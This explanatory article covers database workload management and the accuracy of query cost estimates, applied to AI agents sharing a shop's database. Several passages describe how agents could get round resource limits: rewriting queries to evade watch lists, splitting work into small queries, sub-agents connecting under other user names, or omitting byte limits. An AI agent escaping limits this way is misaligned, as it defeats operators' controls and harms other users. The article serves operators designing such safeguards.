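A 20-minute sales report and a 0.05-second checkout request can share a database if the database treats them differently. Workload management is the part of a database that controls which queries start, wait, slow down or stop. Admission control determines whether to accept a query, scheduling determines when an accepted query starts, and execution control monitors the query as it runs and intervenes if it uses too many resources.

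### From arrival to completion

A database estimates how much work a query's plan will take, and admission control can compare this estimate with a limit. Greenplum is a database for analysing large amounts of data, and its *Conquering Your Database Workloads* describes such a limit. An administrator sets a maximum estimate for a queue, and Greenplum rejects any query above it unless another setting permits exceptions. However, the estimates can be badly wrong, so some heavy queries are admitted and some light ones are rejected.

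An accepted query may still have to wait. The scheduler chooses the order queries start in and limits how many run at once (the multiprogramming level). Too low a limit leaves processors and disks idle, while too high a limit makes queries compete for memory and start writing intermediate results to disk, which slows all of them down.

An agent's own tasks can crowd each other out in the same way. *AOS-Bench* (2026) gave the model GLM-5.3, running in Claude Code, a heavy set of tasks and a fixed allocation of memory. The agent started tasks sooner when they all arrived at once than when they arrived gradually (after 327 seconds instead of 1,190), but it exceeded its memory allocation in 7 of 15 trials instead of 2. Its success rate was also lower, at 29.9% instead of 44.4%. Median processor use stayed at or below 30% while tasks were waiting, so a scheduler based only on processor use would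 have started even more of them.

The queue needs a limit as well. According to SingleStore's *Use the Workload Manager*, a SingleStore administrator can limit both how many queries a group runs at once and how many wait. Suppose the shop's database lets agents run 10 queries and queue another 20. If the agent and its sub-agents send 80 queries, 10 start, 20 wait and the database refuses the other 50.

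A waiting query normally keeps its connection. If the queue had no limit, the 80 queries would still occupy 80 of the shop's 100 connections, even though only ten were using the processor. Scheduling inside the database therefore doesn't replace a limit on connections.

Once a query is running, the database can measure its actual use instead of relying on an estimate. Execution control has four main actions:

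| Action | Work already done | Memory and locks |
|---|---|---|
| Lower the priority | Kept | Held, probably for longer |
| Stop | Lost | Free again |
| Stop and requeue | Lost, then repeated | Free until the query restarts |
| Suspend and resume | Mostly kept | Memory is free, but saved results take up disk space |

Lowering a query's priority can backfire, even though it seems the gentlest choice. Krompass, Kuno and colleagues (2009) warn in *A Testbed for Managing Dynamic Mixed Workloads* that a slowed query may occupy the system for longer. If an agent's query holds a lock that the checkout needs, giving the query less processor time makes the checkout wait longer.

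In *Stop-and-Restart Style Execution for Long Running Decision Support Queries*, Chaudhuri, Kaushik and colleagues propose a method that lets a database stop a query and reuse part of its completed work when the query restarts.

### Giving an agent its own resource group

A resource group is a set of users or sessions to which the database applies common limits. To put agents in one, an operator creates a database user for them, creates a group and assigns the user to it. In TiDB, that could look like this:

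```sql
CREATE RESOURCE GROUP agents
  RU_PER_SEC = 500
  QUERY_LIMIT = (EXEC_ELAPSED = '60s', ACTION = KILL,
                 WATCH = SIMILAR DURATION = '10m');
ALTER USER agent RESOURCE GROUP agents;
```

Databases can limit the resources that a group of users consumes. In TiDB, for example, an administrator can limit a resource group to 500 resource units a second, however many queries its members send. The administrator can also have TiDB stop any of the group's queries that runs for more than 60 seconds. For the next ten minutes, TiDB can then stop the group's queries with the same pattern as soon as they arrive, so an agent that immediately repeats the query does not get another 60 seconds.

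An operator has to decide what counts as the same query, and PingCAP offers three kinds of match. `EXACT` matches only identical text, so an agent can get past it by adding a space. `SIMILAR` ignores specific values such as dates and names. `PLAN` matches queries with the same plan.

`SIMILAR` can also block a corrected query. Suppose an agent requests ten years of orders, gets an error and then requests one week. Only the dates have changed, so TiDB stops the new query too, although it might have finished in a second. A short watch period limits how long the block lasts, but by default a pattern stays on the watch list indefinitely. Changing or deleting the group's query limit does not remove it.

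TiDB can also lower a runaway query's priority or move it to another group. Moving the query suits long reports. An operator could move any query that runs longer than 60 seconds to a group with a small quota, where it would finish slowly without taking much capacity from the checkout.

Oracle calls its resource groups consumer groups, and the earlier example from its documentation sets time and disk limits for a group called HIGH. Each statement has its own allowance of 1,000 megabytes, so 80 simultaneous queries could read 80,000 megabytes in total without any of them exceeding the limit. TiDB's quota of resource units covers the whole group, which makes it more useful against an agent that sends many queries.

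HIGH is also one of Oracle's predefined groups, so other applications may be using it, and a limit strict enough for an exploring agent could stop those applications' reports. It is safer to apply such limits to a group that only agents use, and perhaps to have more than one such group. AWS advises separate resources for agents of different priority, because a busy background agent can otherwise use up the resources that a customer-facing agent needs.

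A database can enforce a group's limits only if it can measure what that group uses. *Enhancing OLAP Resilience at LinkedIn* (2026) explains that some databases use Linux control groups, an operating-system feature that measures and limits the resources used by sets of processes. That would not work for LinkedIn's Pinot database, because each server runs many users' queries inside a single process. The operating system can measure how much memory the process uses, but not how much each user's queries use. Giving each workload its own process would allow separate measurement, but the workloads could then no longer share spare memory and processor time.

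### The Krompass experiments

The researchers behind the testbed, at the Technical University of Munich and Hewlett-Packard, had already simulated several ways of handling heavy queries. In *Dynamic Workload Management for Very Large Data Warehouses*, Krompass, Kuno and colleagues (2007) combined about 1,100 short interactive queries with about 1,700 batch queries, which took roughly 1,000 times as long on average. They made 75 of the batch queries run longer than the database had estimated. The simulated engine ran five queries at a time. When a query overran its estimate, the workload manager stopped it and immediately resubmitted it, allowing two more attempts before cancelling it permanently.

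These actions reduced the batch job's elapsed time by 81% and the interactive job's waiting time by 67%, although the baseline for both figures is unclear from the researchers' slides. More aggressive settings did harm because the manager repeatedly stopped and restarted normal queries. The size of this effect surprised Krompass and colleagues, who reduced these mistakes by sparing queries that were almost finished.

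In 2009, Krompass, Kuno and colleagues compared more policies in *Managing Long-Running Queries*. They again used a simulated engine, which let them repeat workloads that would have taken hours on a real one. Each workload had 400 short queries averaging 30 seconds, 23 medium ones averaging ten minutes and three long ones averaging an hour. The long queries were 0.7% of the queries but took up about 30% of the total query time (180 of 610 minutes).

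The researchers divided long-running queries into six types:

| Type | Did the database expect a long run? | Is progress reasonable? | Share of resources |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected-long | Yes | Yes | Equal |
| Expected-hog | Yes | Yes | More than equal |
| Surprise-long | No | Yes | Equal |
| Surprise-hog | No | Yes | More than equal |
| Overload | No | No | Equal |
| Starving | No | No | Less than equal |

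A timeout treats all six alike, but they need different responses. A starving query is slow because other queries are taking the resources it needs, so stopping it does little for anyone else. In an overload, every query gets a fair share and still makes poor progress, which suggests too many are running at once.

The experiments covered the expected-long, surprise-long and surprise-hog types. For admission control, the researchers tried three limits on estimated cost, as well as no limit. For execution control, they compared doing nothing, stopping a query, stopping and requeuing it, and suspending and resuming it. They also tested four thresholds for taking action:

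- an absolute limit of 5,000 units of simulator time
- an absolute limit of 12,000 units
- a limit of 5,000 units that applied only if the query was less than 30% complete
- a relative limit of 1.2 times the expected cost.

A manager could make a workload finish quickly by removing the slow queries. The researchers therefore added a penalty for each query that the manager wrongly removed. In their example, four queries take 5, 9, 4 and 13 units of time, or 31 in total. The manager correctly removes the 13-unit query but wrongly removes the 9-unit one. The remaining two take 9 units in total, and the penalty for the mistake is 4.5, so the policy's score is 13.5.

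Krompass and colleagues report that the right combination of policies halved the workload's running time in some scenarios, but in others every action the manager could take increased it. If a query has to run eventually and is not using more than its share, interrupting it may only add work.

The relative threshold also made up for inaccurate cost estimates, so that stopping and requeuing a query worked as well as suspending it. This is probably because a relative threshold stops underestimated queries early. Suppose the database estimates that a query will take 30 seconds, but it needs an hour. A threshold of 1.2 times the estimate stops it after 36 seconds, so starting again wastes only 1% of its work. An absolute limit of 30 minutes would waste half of it. The absolute limit would also stop every query that needs an hour, even if the database estimated that time correctly, while the relative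 threshold would give such a query 72 minutes to finish.

These results don't show that operators should copy the factor of 1.2. A query estimated to take 30 seconds but needing 40 would be stopped after 36 seconds and lose its work, and errors of that size are common. The researchers' own testbed allowed urgent queries from company executives to use up to twice their estimates.

The manager's choice of action determined whether the long queries finished. In one comparison, admission control let in two of the three long queries. Neither finished when the manager stopped them, but both finished when it requeued or suspended them. In another comparison, the researchers ran four queries at a time and then ten, which overloaded the engine. In both cases, the manager stopped both of the long queries it had admitted, whichever of the four thresholds it used.

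The testbed shows why fixed settings also go out of date. In one scenario, a demanding query from an executive arrives while the database is serving short sales transactions and monthly reports. The best response is to lower the limit on simultaneous transactions from ten to eight or nine. Lowering it too far makes the transactions miss their target, and lowering it too little makes the executive's query late. When that query ends, the administrator has to raise the limit again, or capacity sits idle.

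### Automatic workload management in Amazon Redshift

Amazon Redshift, a cloud database for analysing large amounts of data, makes such adjustments automatically. *Auto-WLM* (Saxena, Rahman and colleagues, 2023) describes the system that schedules every Redshift query. A small machine-learning model, trained on each customer's own queries, predicts how much time and memory a query will need.

When resources are available, Auto-WLM admits the query. When processors are the bottleneck, it uses Little's law to predict whether running another query would increase throughput, the number of queries completed per minute. Suppose C queries are running and take E seconds each on average, so throughput is C/E. A new query would take e seconds at the current load. Auto-WLM assumes that adding it slows every query by a factor of (C + 1)/C. The new average time and throughput are then

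E′ = E + e/C and T′ = (C + 1)/E′.

T′ is higher than C/E only if e is less than E, meaning the new query is shorter than the current average. For example, ten queries averaging 60 seconds give a throughput of ten queries a minute. Adding a 12-second query raises it to about 10.8, while adding a ten-minute query lowers it to 5.5.

Auto-WLM also reserves some capacity for short queries so they don't get stuck behind long ones. If a query using this capacity takes much longer than predicted, Auto-WLM cancels it and runs it again as a long query. In a test on 100 gigabytes of benchmark data, reserving this capacity cut the 40th-percentile query time by more than 90% but lengthened the slowest query by 20%.

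Predictions were less reliable on more data. Saxena and colleagues report that 2% of all queries entered the short lane by mistake at 100 gigabytes, and 5% did at three terabytes. Far fewer queries entered the lane at the larger size, and 23% of those (267 of 1,165) ran out of time and had to start again, compared with 3% at 100 gigabytes.

Redshift can also cancel and requeue low-priority queries to make room for urgent ones. Auto-WLM waits longer each time before cancelling the same query again, to prevent the endless restarts that Krompass and colleagues saw in 2007. It also compares the time lost to cancellations with the time spent on completed queries, and stops cancelling altogether if the ratio gets too high.

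Administrators can add their own rules. AWS's *WLM query monitoring rules* lists measures these rules can use, such as processor time, data read and rows joined. Redshift checks them every ten seconds and can log a query, cancel it or change its priority. One ready-made rule detects a type of join that often results from a missing join condition. It could catch the earlier example of an agent joining a million-row table to itself, even if the cost estimate were wrong. By default, the rule only logs such queries, so an administrator has to change its action to stop them. Even then, Redshift does not cancel bulk data loads or maintenance commands, so an agent with permission to run those needs another limit.

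As a milder control, an administrator can give each user group a priority. According to AWS's *Query priority*, low-priority queries slow down but keep making progress. This suits an agent exploring data in the background, but it does not limit the agent's total use, because the agent can keep running low-priority queries indefinitely.

### Agents that rewrite or divide their queries

In the Krompass simulations, stopping a query did not change what the clients asked for next, but an agent may respond to the error by writing a different query. Most safeguards against repeated work, including TiDB's watch list and Auto-WLM's longer waits, apply to one query or pattern. An agent that tries ten versions with different structures can therefore run queries for a total of ten minutes under TiDB's 60-second rule, even if TiDB stops every version.

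If the database automatically requeues a stopped query and the agent also sends a replacement, the database may run both, although the agent needs only one of the answers. Requeuing works better for scheduled reports, because they normally have no client writing new versions.

A refusal does not always lead to many retries. *FactGate* (2026) tested coding agents on a ten-row table of expenses, with a gateway that limited how much data each agent could see in total. The agents typically counted the rows and then tried to list them all. The refusal added one step and did not make their answers less accurate. But this was a pilot with 36 runs, some of them without the gateway, and the agents had an easy alternative, which may not exist for a query over billions of rows.

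Rewriting a query can also weaken a relative threshold, because the agent gets more time if the new version has a higher estimate. At a factor of 1.2, a query that the database expects to take five hours may run for six without looking abnormal. An absolute limit, or admission control based on estimated resource use, is still necessary for predictably heavy queries.

Many small queries can avoid both kinds of threshold, just as they avoid a timeout. Redshift's rules might miss two-second queries, since each could start and finish between two checks. Auto-WLM's throughput test would favour them because they are short. They could also fill the short lane and delay the dashboards and other quick queries it is meant to protect.

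Giurgiu and Nidd argue that existing databases are poorly suited to both the number and the variety of these small queries. Each query may look at a different table or column, so the database can't use one to predict much about the resources the next will need. Hundreds of agents listing tables and columns at once can also compete for locks on the database's internal catalogue. Other users may then have to wait even though the processors and disks have spare capacity.

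A quota for the whole group works much better when an agent splits its work across many queries. With a quota of 500 resource units a second, an agent can use at most 30,000 a minute, whether it sends one query or 3,000. But the quota must cover every route to the database. According to AWS, Redshift runs queries without an assigned user or query group in the default queue, so a sub-agent that connects under a different user name could escape its parent's limits.

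Liu and colleagues propose letting agents tell the database more about their queries. An agent could send ten queries with a note that it is still exploring and needs only three of the answers, and the database could run only the three that take the least computation. This would reduce the total work instead of just delaying it. But if agents could also set their own priorities, every agent might call its work urgent, so the operator would still have to set each group's share.

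Retries may also keep a database overloaded after the original cause is gone, a condition known as metastable failure. Charapko, Demirbas and Vig (2026) argue that engineers should use simulations to find agent-induced failures of this kind before they happen in production. Their simulator revealed failures in execution control systems that ordinary benchmarks did not show. A benchmark usually sends a fixed set of queries, whereas an agent's next query depends on what happened to its last one.

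## How accurate are database cost estimates?

Greenplum's admission limit and the relative thresholds in the Krompass experiments both depend on the database's estimate of how much work a query will take. A database makes this estimate for every query to choose a plan. PostgreSQL's `EXPLAIN` command shows the estimate without running the query, usually within milliseconds. The estimate is usually accurate for a query on a single table, but it is often wrong by a factor of ten or more when a query joins several tables. Predictions are least reliable for the rare queries that use the most resources.

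### From statistics to a cost

The database first estimates the cardinality of each step in a plan, meaning the number of rows the step will produce. PostgreSQL does this using statistics on every column, such as its most common values, the spread of the others and the number of distinct values. It calculates these statistics from a sample of the table's rows.

A formula then turns the cardinalities into a cost. Kleerekoper, Navaridas and Lujan (2019), in *Can the Optimizer Cost be Used to Predict Query Execution Times?*, give PostgreSQL's formula as

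C = n_s·c_s + n_r·c_r + n_t·c_t + n_i·c_i + n_o·c_o

Each n is an estimated count: pages (fixed-size blocks of a table) read in sequence, pages read at random, rows, index entries, and operations such as comparisons. Each c is a constant for the cost of one of them. By default, reading a page in sequence costs 1, processing a row costs 0.01 and an operation costs 0.0025. If a table has 1,000,000 rows on 10,000 pages, scanning it with one filter costs

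10,000 × 1 + 1,000,000 × 0.01 + 1,000,000 × 0.0025 = 22,500.

PostgreSQL's cost estimates are in arbitrary units, not seconds, according to its documentation. Only their relative values matter. These are enough for the optimizer, the part of the database that chooses the query plan, because it only has to find the plan with the lowest estimated cost.

A join matches rows from two tables, and PostgreSQL estimates the number of matches as

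|T₁ ⋈ T₂| = |T₁| × |T₂| / max(d₁, d₂)

where |T₁| and |T₂| are the numbers of rows in the two tables, and d₁ and d₂ are the numbers of distinct values in the columns that have to match. Suppose the online shop has 1,000,000 orders from 50,000 customers. If a query matches each order with its customer, the formula gives 1,000,000 × 50,000 / 50,000 = 1,000,000 rows. This is correct, because each order belongs to one customer.

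Leis, Gubichev and colleagues (2015), in *How Good Are Query Optimizers, Really?*, list three assumptions behind PostgreSQL's estimates:

- Uniformity: apart from the most common values, all values in a column occur equally often.
- Independence: conditions on different columns are unrelated, so the database can multiply their probabilities.
- Inclusion: when a query joins two columns, every value in the column with fewer distinct values also occurs in the other.

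Real data often violates these assumptions. Suppose 500 of the shop's customers are wholesalers, who place 40% of all orders. For a query for the wholesalers' orders, the formula gives 1,000,000 × 500 / 50,000 = 10,000 rows, but the true number is 400,000. When the inclusion assumption fails, the estimate can be too high instead. If a query joins the orders to a list of 50,000 newsletter subscribers, and half of them have never bought anything, the estimate will probably be about twice the true number.

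Independence can fail even within one table. The retrospective *Still Asking* (Leis, Gubichev and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a search for Honda Accords, in which the condition "make is Honda" adds nothing to "model is Accord". Suppose a table lists 1,000,000 cars, of which 5% are Hondas and 1% are Accords. A database that assumes independence will estimate that there are 1,000,000 × 0.05 × 0.01 = 500 Honda Accords. The actual number is 10,000, because every Accord is a Honda.

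Researchers usually measure such errors with the q-error, the factor by which an estimate differs from the true value in either direction:

q = max(estimate / truth, truth / estimate)

A perfect estimate has a q-error of 1. The estimate of 500 cars has a q-error of 10,000 / 500 = 20, and an estimate of 200,000 would have the same q-error. An administrator can prevent the underestimate by having PostgreSQL collect joint statistics on the two columns. PostgreSQL doesn't do this by default, and the administrator has to know which columns are related.

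### Errors on real data

Leis and colleagues measured these errors in 2015 by loading data from the Internet Movie Database into five systems: PostgreSQL, a research database called HyPer and three unnamed commercial products. They wrote 113 queries that a film enthusiast might ask, with an average of eight joins each, and compared each system's estimates of the number of rows in the intermediate results with the true numbers.

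Most single-table estimates were good, with a median q-error between 1.00 and 1.06 in every system, but the worst had q-errors of 207 in PostgreSQL and 104,000 in one of the commercial products. HyPer estimates how many rows match a condition by testing it on 1,000 random rows, which fails when matches are rare. If one row in 100,000 matches, there is a 99% chance that the sample contains no match, in which case HyPer falls back on a rough guess.

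Joins were much harder to estimate. PostgreSQL's estimates were wrong by a factor of ten or more in 16% of cases with one join, 32% with two and 52% with three. The best commercial system was only somewhat better, at 15%, 25% and 36%. Errors grow because the estimate for each join builds on the estimate for the step before it. If each of five joins multiplies the error by three, the final q-error is 3⁵ = 243.

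None of the five systems detected relationships between columns in different tables. For example, actors born in Paris are more likely to appear in French films, but the databases treated birthplace and country of production as unrelated. This usually made their estimates too low.

PostgreSQL's estimates even depended on how the researchers wrote a query. For one query with two joins and a true result of 2,600 rows, PostgreSQL estimated 3, 9, 128 or 310 rows, depending on the order of the tables and conditions in the text. An agent that rewrites a query could therefore change the estimate a hundredfold without changing the result, even if it isn't trying to get around a limit.

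More accurate statistics do not always improve a database's estimates. PostgreSQL had underestimated the number of distinct values in large tables, so Leis and colleagues replaced its counts with the true ones. PostgreSQL divides by these counts when it estimates the size of a join, so the higher counts lowered its estimates. Most of the estimates were already too low, and correcting the counts made the bias worse by removing an error that had partly offset it.

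An operator also can't correct the estimates by multiplying them all by the same factor. Leis and colleagues report in *Still Asking* that databases tend to overestimate as the number of joins increases on SQLStorm, a newer benchmark with queries written by language models. An agent's queries may resemble SQLStorm's more than the film queries, but its database may be quite different from either benchmark's, so the operator would have to measure the errors on the agent's own queries.

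### When a bad estimate makes a query slow

A bad estimate can also lead the database to choose a slow plan. A nested loop, in its simplest form, joins two tables by comparing every row of one with every row of the other. This works well if one side has only a few rows. Suppose a query matches the Honda Accords with 1,000,000 repair records. For the estimated 500 cars, a nested loop would need 500 million comparisons, which take ten seconds at 50 million a second. For the actual 10,000 cars, it needs ten billion comparisons and takes 200 seconds. A hash join, which builds a lookup table from one side, would read each table only once.

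To measure the effect of wrong cardinality estimates, Leis and colleagues changed PostgreSQL to accept the true cardinalities in place of its own estimates. About 11% of the film queries were at least ten times slower with PostgreSQL's estimates than with the true cardinalities. According to the retrospective, roughly 10% of the queries didn't finish in a reasonable time because of errors in the estimates. In most of these, PostgreSQL had chosen a nested loop because its estimates of the number of rows were very low.

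The researchers prevented most of the slowdowns without improving the estimates. When they turned off nested-loop joins that don't use an index, every query finished. They also let the lookup tables for hash joins grow while a query ran, a change that PostgreSQL adopted in its next version. With both changes, fewer than 4% of the queries were more than twice as slow as with the true cardinalities. But this test used few indexes. When the researchers added more, PostgreSQL had more plans to choose from, and that share rose to 40%.

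A database can run a query quickly even if its estimate is wrong by a factor of 1,000. That does not help a preflight check, which relies only on the estimate.

The cost formula adds much less error than the cardinality estimates. When Leis and colleagues supplied the true cardinalities and fitted a straight line to convert cost into time, the median error in the predicted running time was 38%. Adjusting the constants for data held in memory reduced it to 30%. The retrospective cites Guy Lohman, who worked on query optimization at IBM for many years. In his experience, the cost formula adds an error of at most 30%, while cardinality estimates can be wrong by many orders of magnitude.

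### Learning from past queries

Many researchers have tried to improve cardinality estimates with machine learning. Some models learn from past queries and their true results, while others learn the distribution of the data. Independent studies have found lower q-errors from these models on standard benchmarks. But according to the retrospective, industry had not widely adopted them by 2025, because they take substantial resources to train, adapt poorly to changing data and can fail unpredictably.

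Some of the comparisons were also unfair to the older methods. Rashedi and Moerkotte (2025), in *The Accuracy of Cardinality Estimators*, point out that many studies tuned the learned models carefully but apparently left PostgreSQL on its default settings. They tested both kinds of estimator on geographical data, estimating how many points lie inside a rectangle, and their results did not confirm that learned estimators are more accurate.

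Correcting only some of a database's row estimates can make it choose worse plans, a problem researchers call "fleeing from knowledge to ignorance". IBM's LEO project recorded how many rows each step of a query actually produced and used these numbers to plan later queries. If a plan produces a million rows instead of the expected thousand, LEO corrects the estimate for that plan. The alternatives it has never run still have estimates that are too low, so they now look faster, and the database may switch to one that is even slower.

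Another approach is to replace the cost formula with a learned cost model, which predicts a plan's running time from records of earlier queries. *How Good are Learned Cost Models, Really?* (Heinrich, Luthra and colleagues, 2025) compared seven such models with PostgreSQL, after converting PostgreSQL's costs into seconds. On the film data, all seven had a lower median q-error than PostgreSQL.

The researchers then tested whether the models could choose good join orders for 70 film queries. They listed every possible order for each query and took the one that each model predicted would be fastest. PostgreSQL's choices took 510 seconds in total, while those of the learned models took up to 832. (The paper's detailed results give slightly different totals of 518 and 830 seconds, with 530 for the best learned model and 446 for perfect choices.)

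When Heinrich and colleagues added more indexes, however, most of the learned models were better than PostgreSQL at choosing how to carry out a join. Combining the two approaches also looks promising. DACE, a model that uses PostgreSQL's cost estimate as one of its inputs, chose the fastest type of join for 82% of test queries on the film data, but for only 44% without that input.

### Choosing a plan or predicting its running time

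A model can have the lower median error and still choose worse plans, because the choice depends only on which plan has the lowest predicted time. Suppose three plans for the same query take 2, 5 and 11 seconds. One model predicts 20, 50 and 110 seconds. Its q-error is 10 for every plan, but it chooses the fastest. Another model predicts 4, 3 and 10 seconds. Its q-errors are all 2 or less, but it chooses the plan that takes 5 seconds.

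One of the models in the Heinrich study, MSCN, takes only the text of a query as input, not its plan, so it predicted the same running time for all 120 possible join orders of one query. Its median q-error of 2.23 was reasonable, but its predictions could not be used to choose between the plans.

A cost estimate can also lead to fast plans even if it cannot predict running time. In *T3*, Rieger and Neumann (2025) developed a running-time predictor and used it to choose join orders for the film queries. The resulting plans took 1.366 seconds in total, compared with 1.348 seconds for plans chosen using only a count of the rows in all the intermediate results, which cannot predict a running time.

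Even if a database chooses good query plans, its cost estimates may not be accurate enough for an operator to predict how long an agent's query will occupy the database.

### Predicting running times

The simplest predictor converts the optimizer's cost estimate into seconds with a straight line. When Kleerekoper and colleagues tried this, the average error was about 100% of the true running time on one standard benchmark and more than 350,000% on another. Nearest-neighbour regression, which averages the running times of past queries with a similar cost, did far better, with an average error of only 1.5% on the first benchmark.

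That result probably does not apply to agents. The benchmark has 22 query templates, and the researchers ran 100 versions of each, changing only values such as names and dates. The method could therefore nearly always find an almost identical query in its records. An agent's exploratory queries may not resemble any query in the records. The researchers also ran one query at a time, so other users' queries never slowed the one being measured.

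T3 uses more information about the plan. It divides the plan into pipelines, which are sequences of steps that rows pass through without the database having to store them in between. For each pipeline, T3 predicts the time per row and multiplies it by the number of rows. This makes cardinality errors especially damaging, because an estimate with ten times too few rows also makes the predicted time about ten times too short. Rieger and Neumann measured the effect on a database that T3 had never seen, and found these q-errors:

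| Cardinalities in training | Cardinalities in the test | Median | 90th percentile | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True | True | 1.2 | 2.0 | 1.5 |
| True | Estimated | 1.5 | 11.6 | 4.9 |
| Estimated | Estimated | 1.5 | 5.9 | 7.5 |

A preflight check has to use estimated cardinalities, since the true ones are known only after the query has run. With estimates, T3's median error hardly changed, but its largest errors grew a lot. Training T3 on estimates helped it compensate for common mistakes and cut the 90th percentile error from 11.6 to 5.9, but the average error rose because a few predictions were wrong by much more than before.

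*Stage*, by Wu, Marcus and colleagues (2024), describes a successor to the running-time predictor in Redshift's Auto-WLM. Stage works in three steps:

1. If the same query has run recently, Stage predicts its running time from that record.
2. Otherwise, a small model trained on the customer's own queries makes a prediction and estimates how uncertain it is.
3. If that model is uncertain and expects a long query, a larger model trained on many customers' queries takes over.

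Amazon had deployed only the first two steps when the paper appeared, because the larger model was sometimes less accurate than the small one. Some nearly identical plans from different customers had very different running times, and more training data can't resolve such cases.

In a simulation, Stage reduced customers' average wait for an answer by 20% compared with the older predictor. Perfect predictions would have reduced it by 44%. Much of Stage's advantage came from repeated queries, which made up 62% of all queries. On the rest, the small model's average error was 21.5 seconds, slightly worse than the older predictor's 19.1. An agent that writes a new query each time would get little benefit from the first step.

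Some of the error comes from the state of the database rather than the query. Wu and colleagues saw the same query take tens of seconds one time and several hundred another, depending on how busy the database was and which data it already had in memory. *Uncertainty Aware Query Execution Time Prediction* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2014) describes a method that predicts a range of likely running times instead of a single number, by treating the cardinalities and cost constants as uncertain. The errors it predicted were strongly correlated with the actual ones. With a range, an operator could treat a query predicted to take between 50 and 70 seconds differently from one predicted to take between five seconds and an hour, even if the best single guess for both is a minute.

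How accurate an estimate needs to be depends on the decision it informs. Suppose a 30-second query belongs in Redshift's queue for long queries. A prediction of 900 seconds would put it there, but a prediction of 5 seconds would not, even though 5 is much closer to 30. *Tailwind* (2026) describes a system that decides when to run part of a query on a specialised accelerator. In most tests, the system kept most of its speed advantage with q-errors of up to 3, although the tests covered underestimates only up to a factor of 2.

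### Rare, expensive queries

A predictor can have a low median error and still miss nearly all of the heaviest queries. Wu and colleagues tested Stage on 27.4 million queries from some of Redshift's highest-paying customers, and only about one query in 300 ran for more than five minutes. If Stage had predicted one second for each of these, its median error would hardly have changed. The errors for each range of running times are more informative:

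| Actual running time | Number of queries | Median error | 90th percentile of error | 90th percentile of q-error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 10 seconds | 22,015,851 | 0.3 s | 7.4 s | 26.3 |
| 10–60 seconds | 5,085,965 | 2.6 s | 13.7 s | 2.2 |
| 1–2 minutes | 163,913 | 24 s | 85 s | 4.6 |
| 2–5 minutes | 83,590 | 70 s | 206 s | 5.8 |
| Over 5 minutes | 92,041 | 236 s | 1,496 s | 6.1 |

The high q-errors for the shortest queries are mostly harmless, since it rarely matters whether a query takes 0.01 or 0.2 seconds. Errors for the longest queries matter much more. One in ten of those predictions was wrong by a factor of more than six, so the prediction for a ten-minute query could be less than 100 seconds. The average q-error for this group was 1,084, so some predictions were wrong by far more. Stage probably predicted that those queries would finish almost immediately, because overestimating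 such a long query by a factor of 1,000 would mean predicting that it would take more than three days.

If agents carry out 1,000 tasks with 13 queries each, and the queries have the same mix of running times as Redshift's, about 44 of the 13,000 queries will run for more than five minutes. Stage's estimates will be off by a factor of more than six for about four of those 44. Four queries would barely change any average, but they could occupy a large share of the shop's database for much of an hour.

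A small study of Google's BigQuery had a similar result. Pathak (2026), in *Pre-Execution Query Slot-Time Prediction in Cloud Data Warehouses*, trained a model to predict slot-time, a measure of the computing capacity a query uses. For the 282 test queries with a significant cost, the model's average error was 3.1 slot-minutes, compared with 5.0 for always guessing the overall average. For the 22 queries that used at least 20 slot-minutes, the model did worse than that guess (19.5 against 16.5) and usually underestimated slot-time. With only 22 queries, the comparison is uncertain, and it slightly favours the guess because Pathak calculated the overall average from the test queries.

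The optimizer's choices make underestimates more common. It picks the plan with the lowest estimated cost, which may be low because the plan uses few resources or because the optimizer underestimated them. Suppose 100 plans would all take 100 seconds, but their estimates range from 10 to 1,000. The optimizer will choose the plan with an estimate of 10. So even if overestimates and underestimates are equally common across all the plans, the database will mostly run plans whose costs were underestimated.

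The training data for learned models also often leaves out the slowest queries. Heinrich and colleagues stopped every training query after 30 seconds. Slow nested loops tend to time out, so the training data may include only fast ones, and a model may learn that nested loops are a good choice. Pathak also excluded queries that had timed out. If an operator trains a predictor on a database with a 60-second timeout, the training data may not include any queries that run for an hour.

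An operator who wants to use estimates to refuse queries should therefore test them separately on heavy queries and count how many received low estimates. Calculated worst-case bounds avoid underestimates, but they are often much less accurate than ordinary estimates. To get examples of heavy queries, the operator can run a sample of the queries that timed out to completion on a copy of the database, although some might take days. Recording the same very long running time for every timeout doesn't work well, according to Heinrich and colleagues, because a model can't learn from it how long the stopped queries would have run.

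## When is a cost prediction good enough to refuse an action?

A preflight check can mistakenly allow an action that uses a lot of resources, or mistakenly refuse one that would have used few. Lowering the threshold for refusal reduces the first kind of error and increases the second.

Because very heavy queries are rare, even a fairly accurate check will mostly refuse light ones. Suppose agents send the shop's database 10,000 queries, of which 100 are too heavy. The check catches 80 of the heavy queries, but it also flags 5% of the other 9,900:

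| | Refused | Allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Heavy queries | 80 | 20 |
| Light queries | 495 | 9,405 |

Only 80 of the 575 refusals, or 14%, are right. The check may still be worth having if a heavy query does much more harm than a wrong refusal. Let M be the cost of a heavy query that runs, and R the cost of refusing a light one, such as the time and tokens the agent spends on finding another way. If a query has a probability p of being heavy, refusing it is worthwhile when

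p × M > (1 − p) × R, or p > R / (R + M).

With M = $50 and R = $1, the operator should refuse any query with more than about a 2% chance of being heavy. The 575 refusals then prevent $4,000 of harm and cost $495. If a heavy query costs only $5, the same refusals prevent only $400 of harm, so the shop would be better off without the check.

A stricter check might catch only 60 heavy queries and wrongly refuse 99 light ones. A larger share of its refusals would be right (38%), but that alone does not make it better. The original check catches 20 more heavy queries but wrongly refuses 396 more light ones, so it is the better choice if M is more than about 20 times R.

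Databases predict a query's cost but don't give the probability that it will be heavy. An operator can estimate that probability from the share of past queries with similar cost predictions that were heavy.

Like false timeouts, wrong refusals add up over a run. *A Cost-Aware Agentic Architecture for NL-to-SQL over Nested Enterprise Schemas* (2026) compared four systems that answer questions by querying a database, and their median number of queries per question ranged from 4 to 20. If the check wrongly refuses 5% of light queries, independently of each other, it will interrupt 19% of runs with 4 light queries and 64% of runs with 20. Heavy queries also get another chance to pass each time the agent rewrites them. If each version has a 20% chance of passing, an agent that tries three will get one through about half the time.

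### BigQuery's limit on bytes

A refusal is easier to justify when the cost depends on information the system already has. Under on-demand pricing, BigQuery charges $6.25 per tebibyte (about 1.1 trillion bytes) of data a query reads. It stores each column separately and can divide a table into partitions, for example by date, so it can add up the sizes of the columns and partitions a query needs without reading them.

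Google Cloud's *Estimate and control costs* describes a dry run, which checks a query and returns the number of bytes it would read, without running it. It also describes a "maximum bytes billed" setting. If the estimate is above this limit, the query fails before it starts, at no charge. The error message includes the limit the query would have needed, so an agent can tell how far over it was. But the limit is part of each query request, so the agent's database tool has to set it. An agent that writes its own requests could leave it out.

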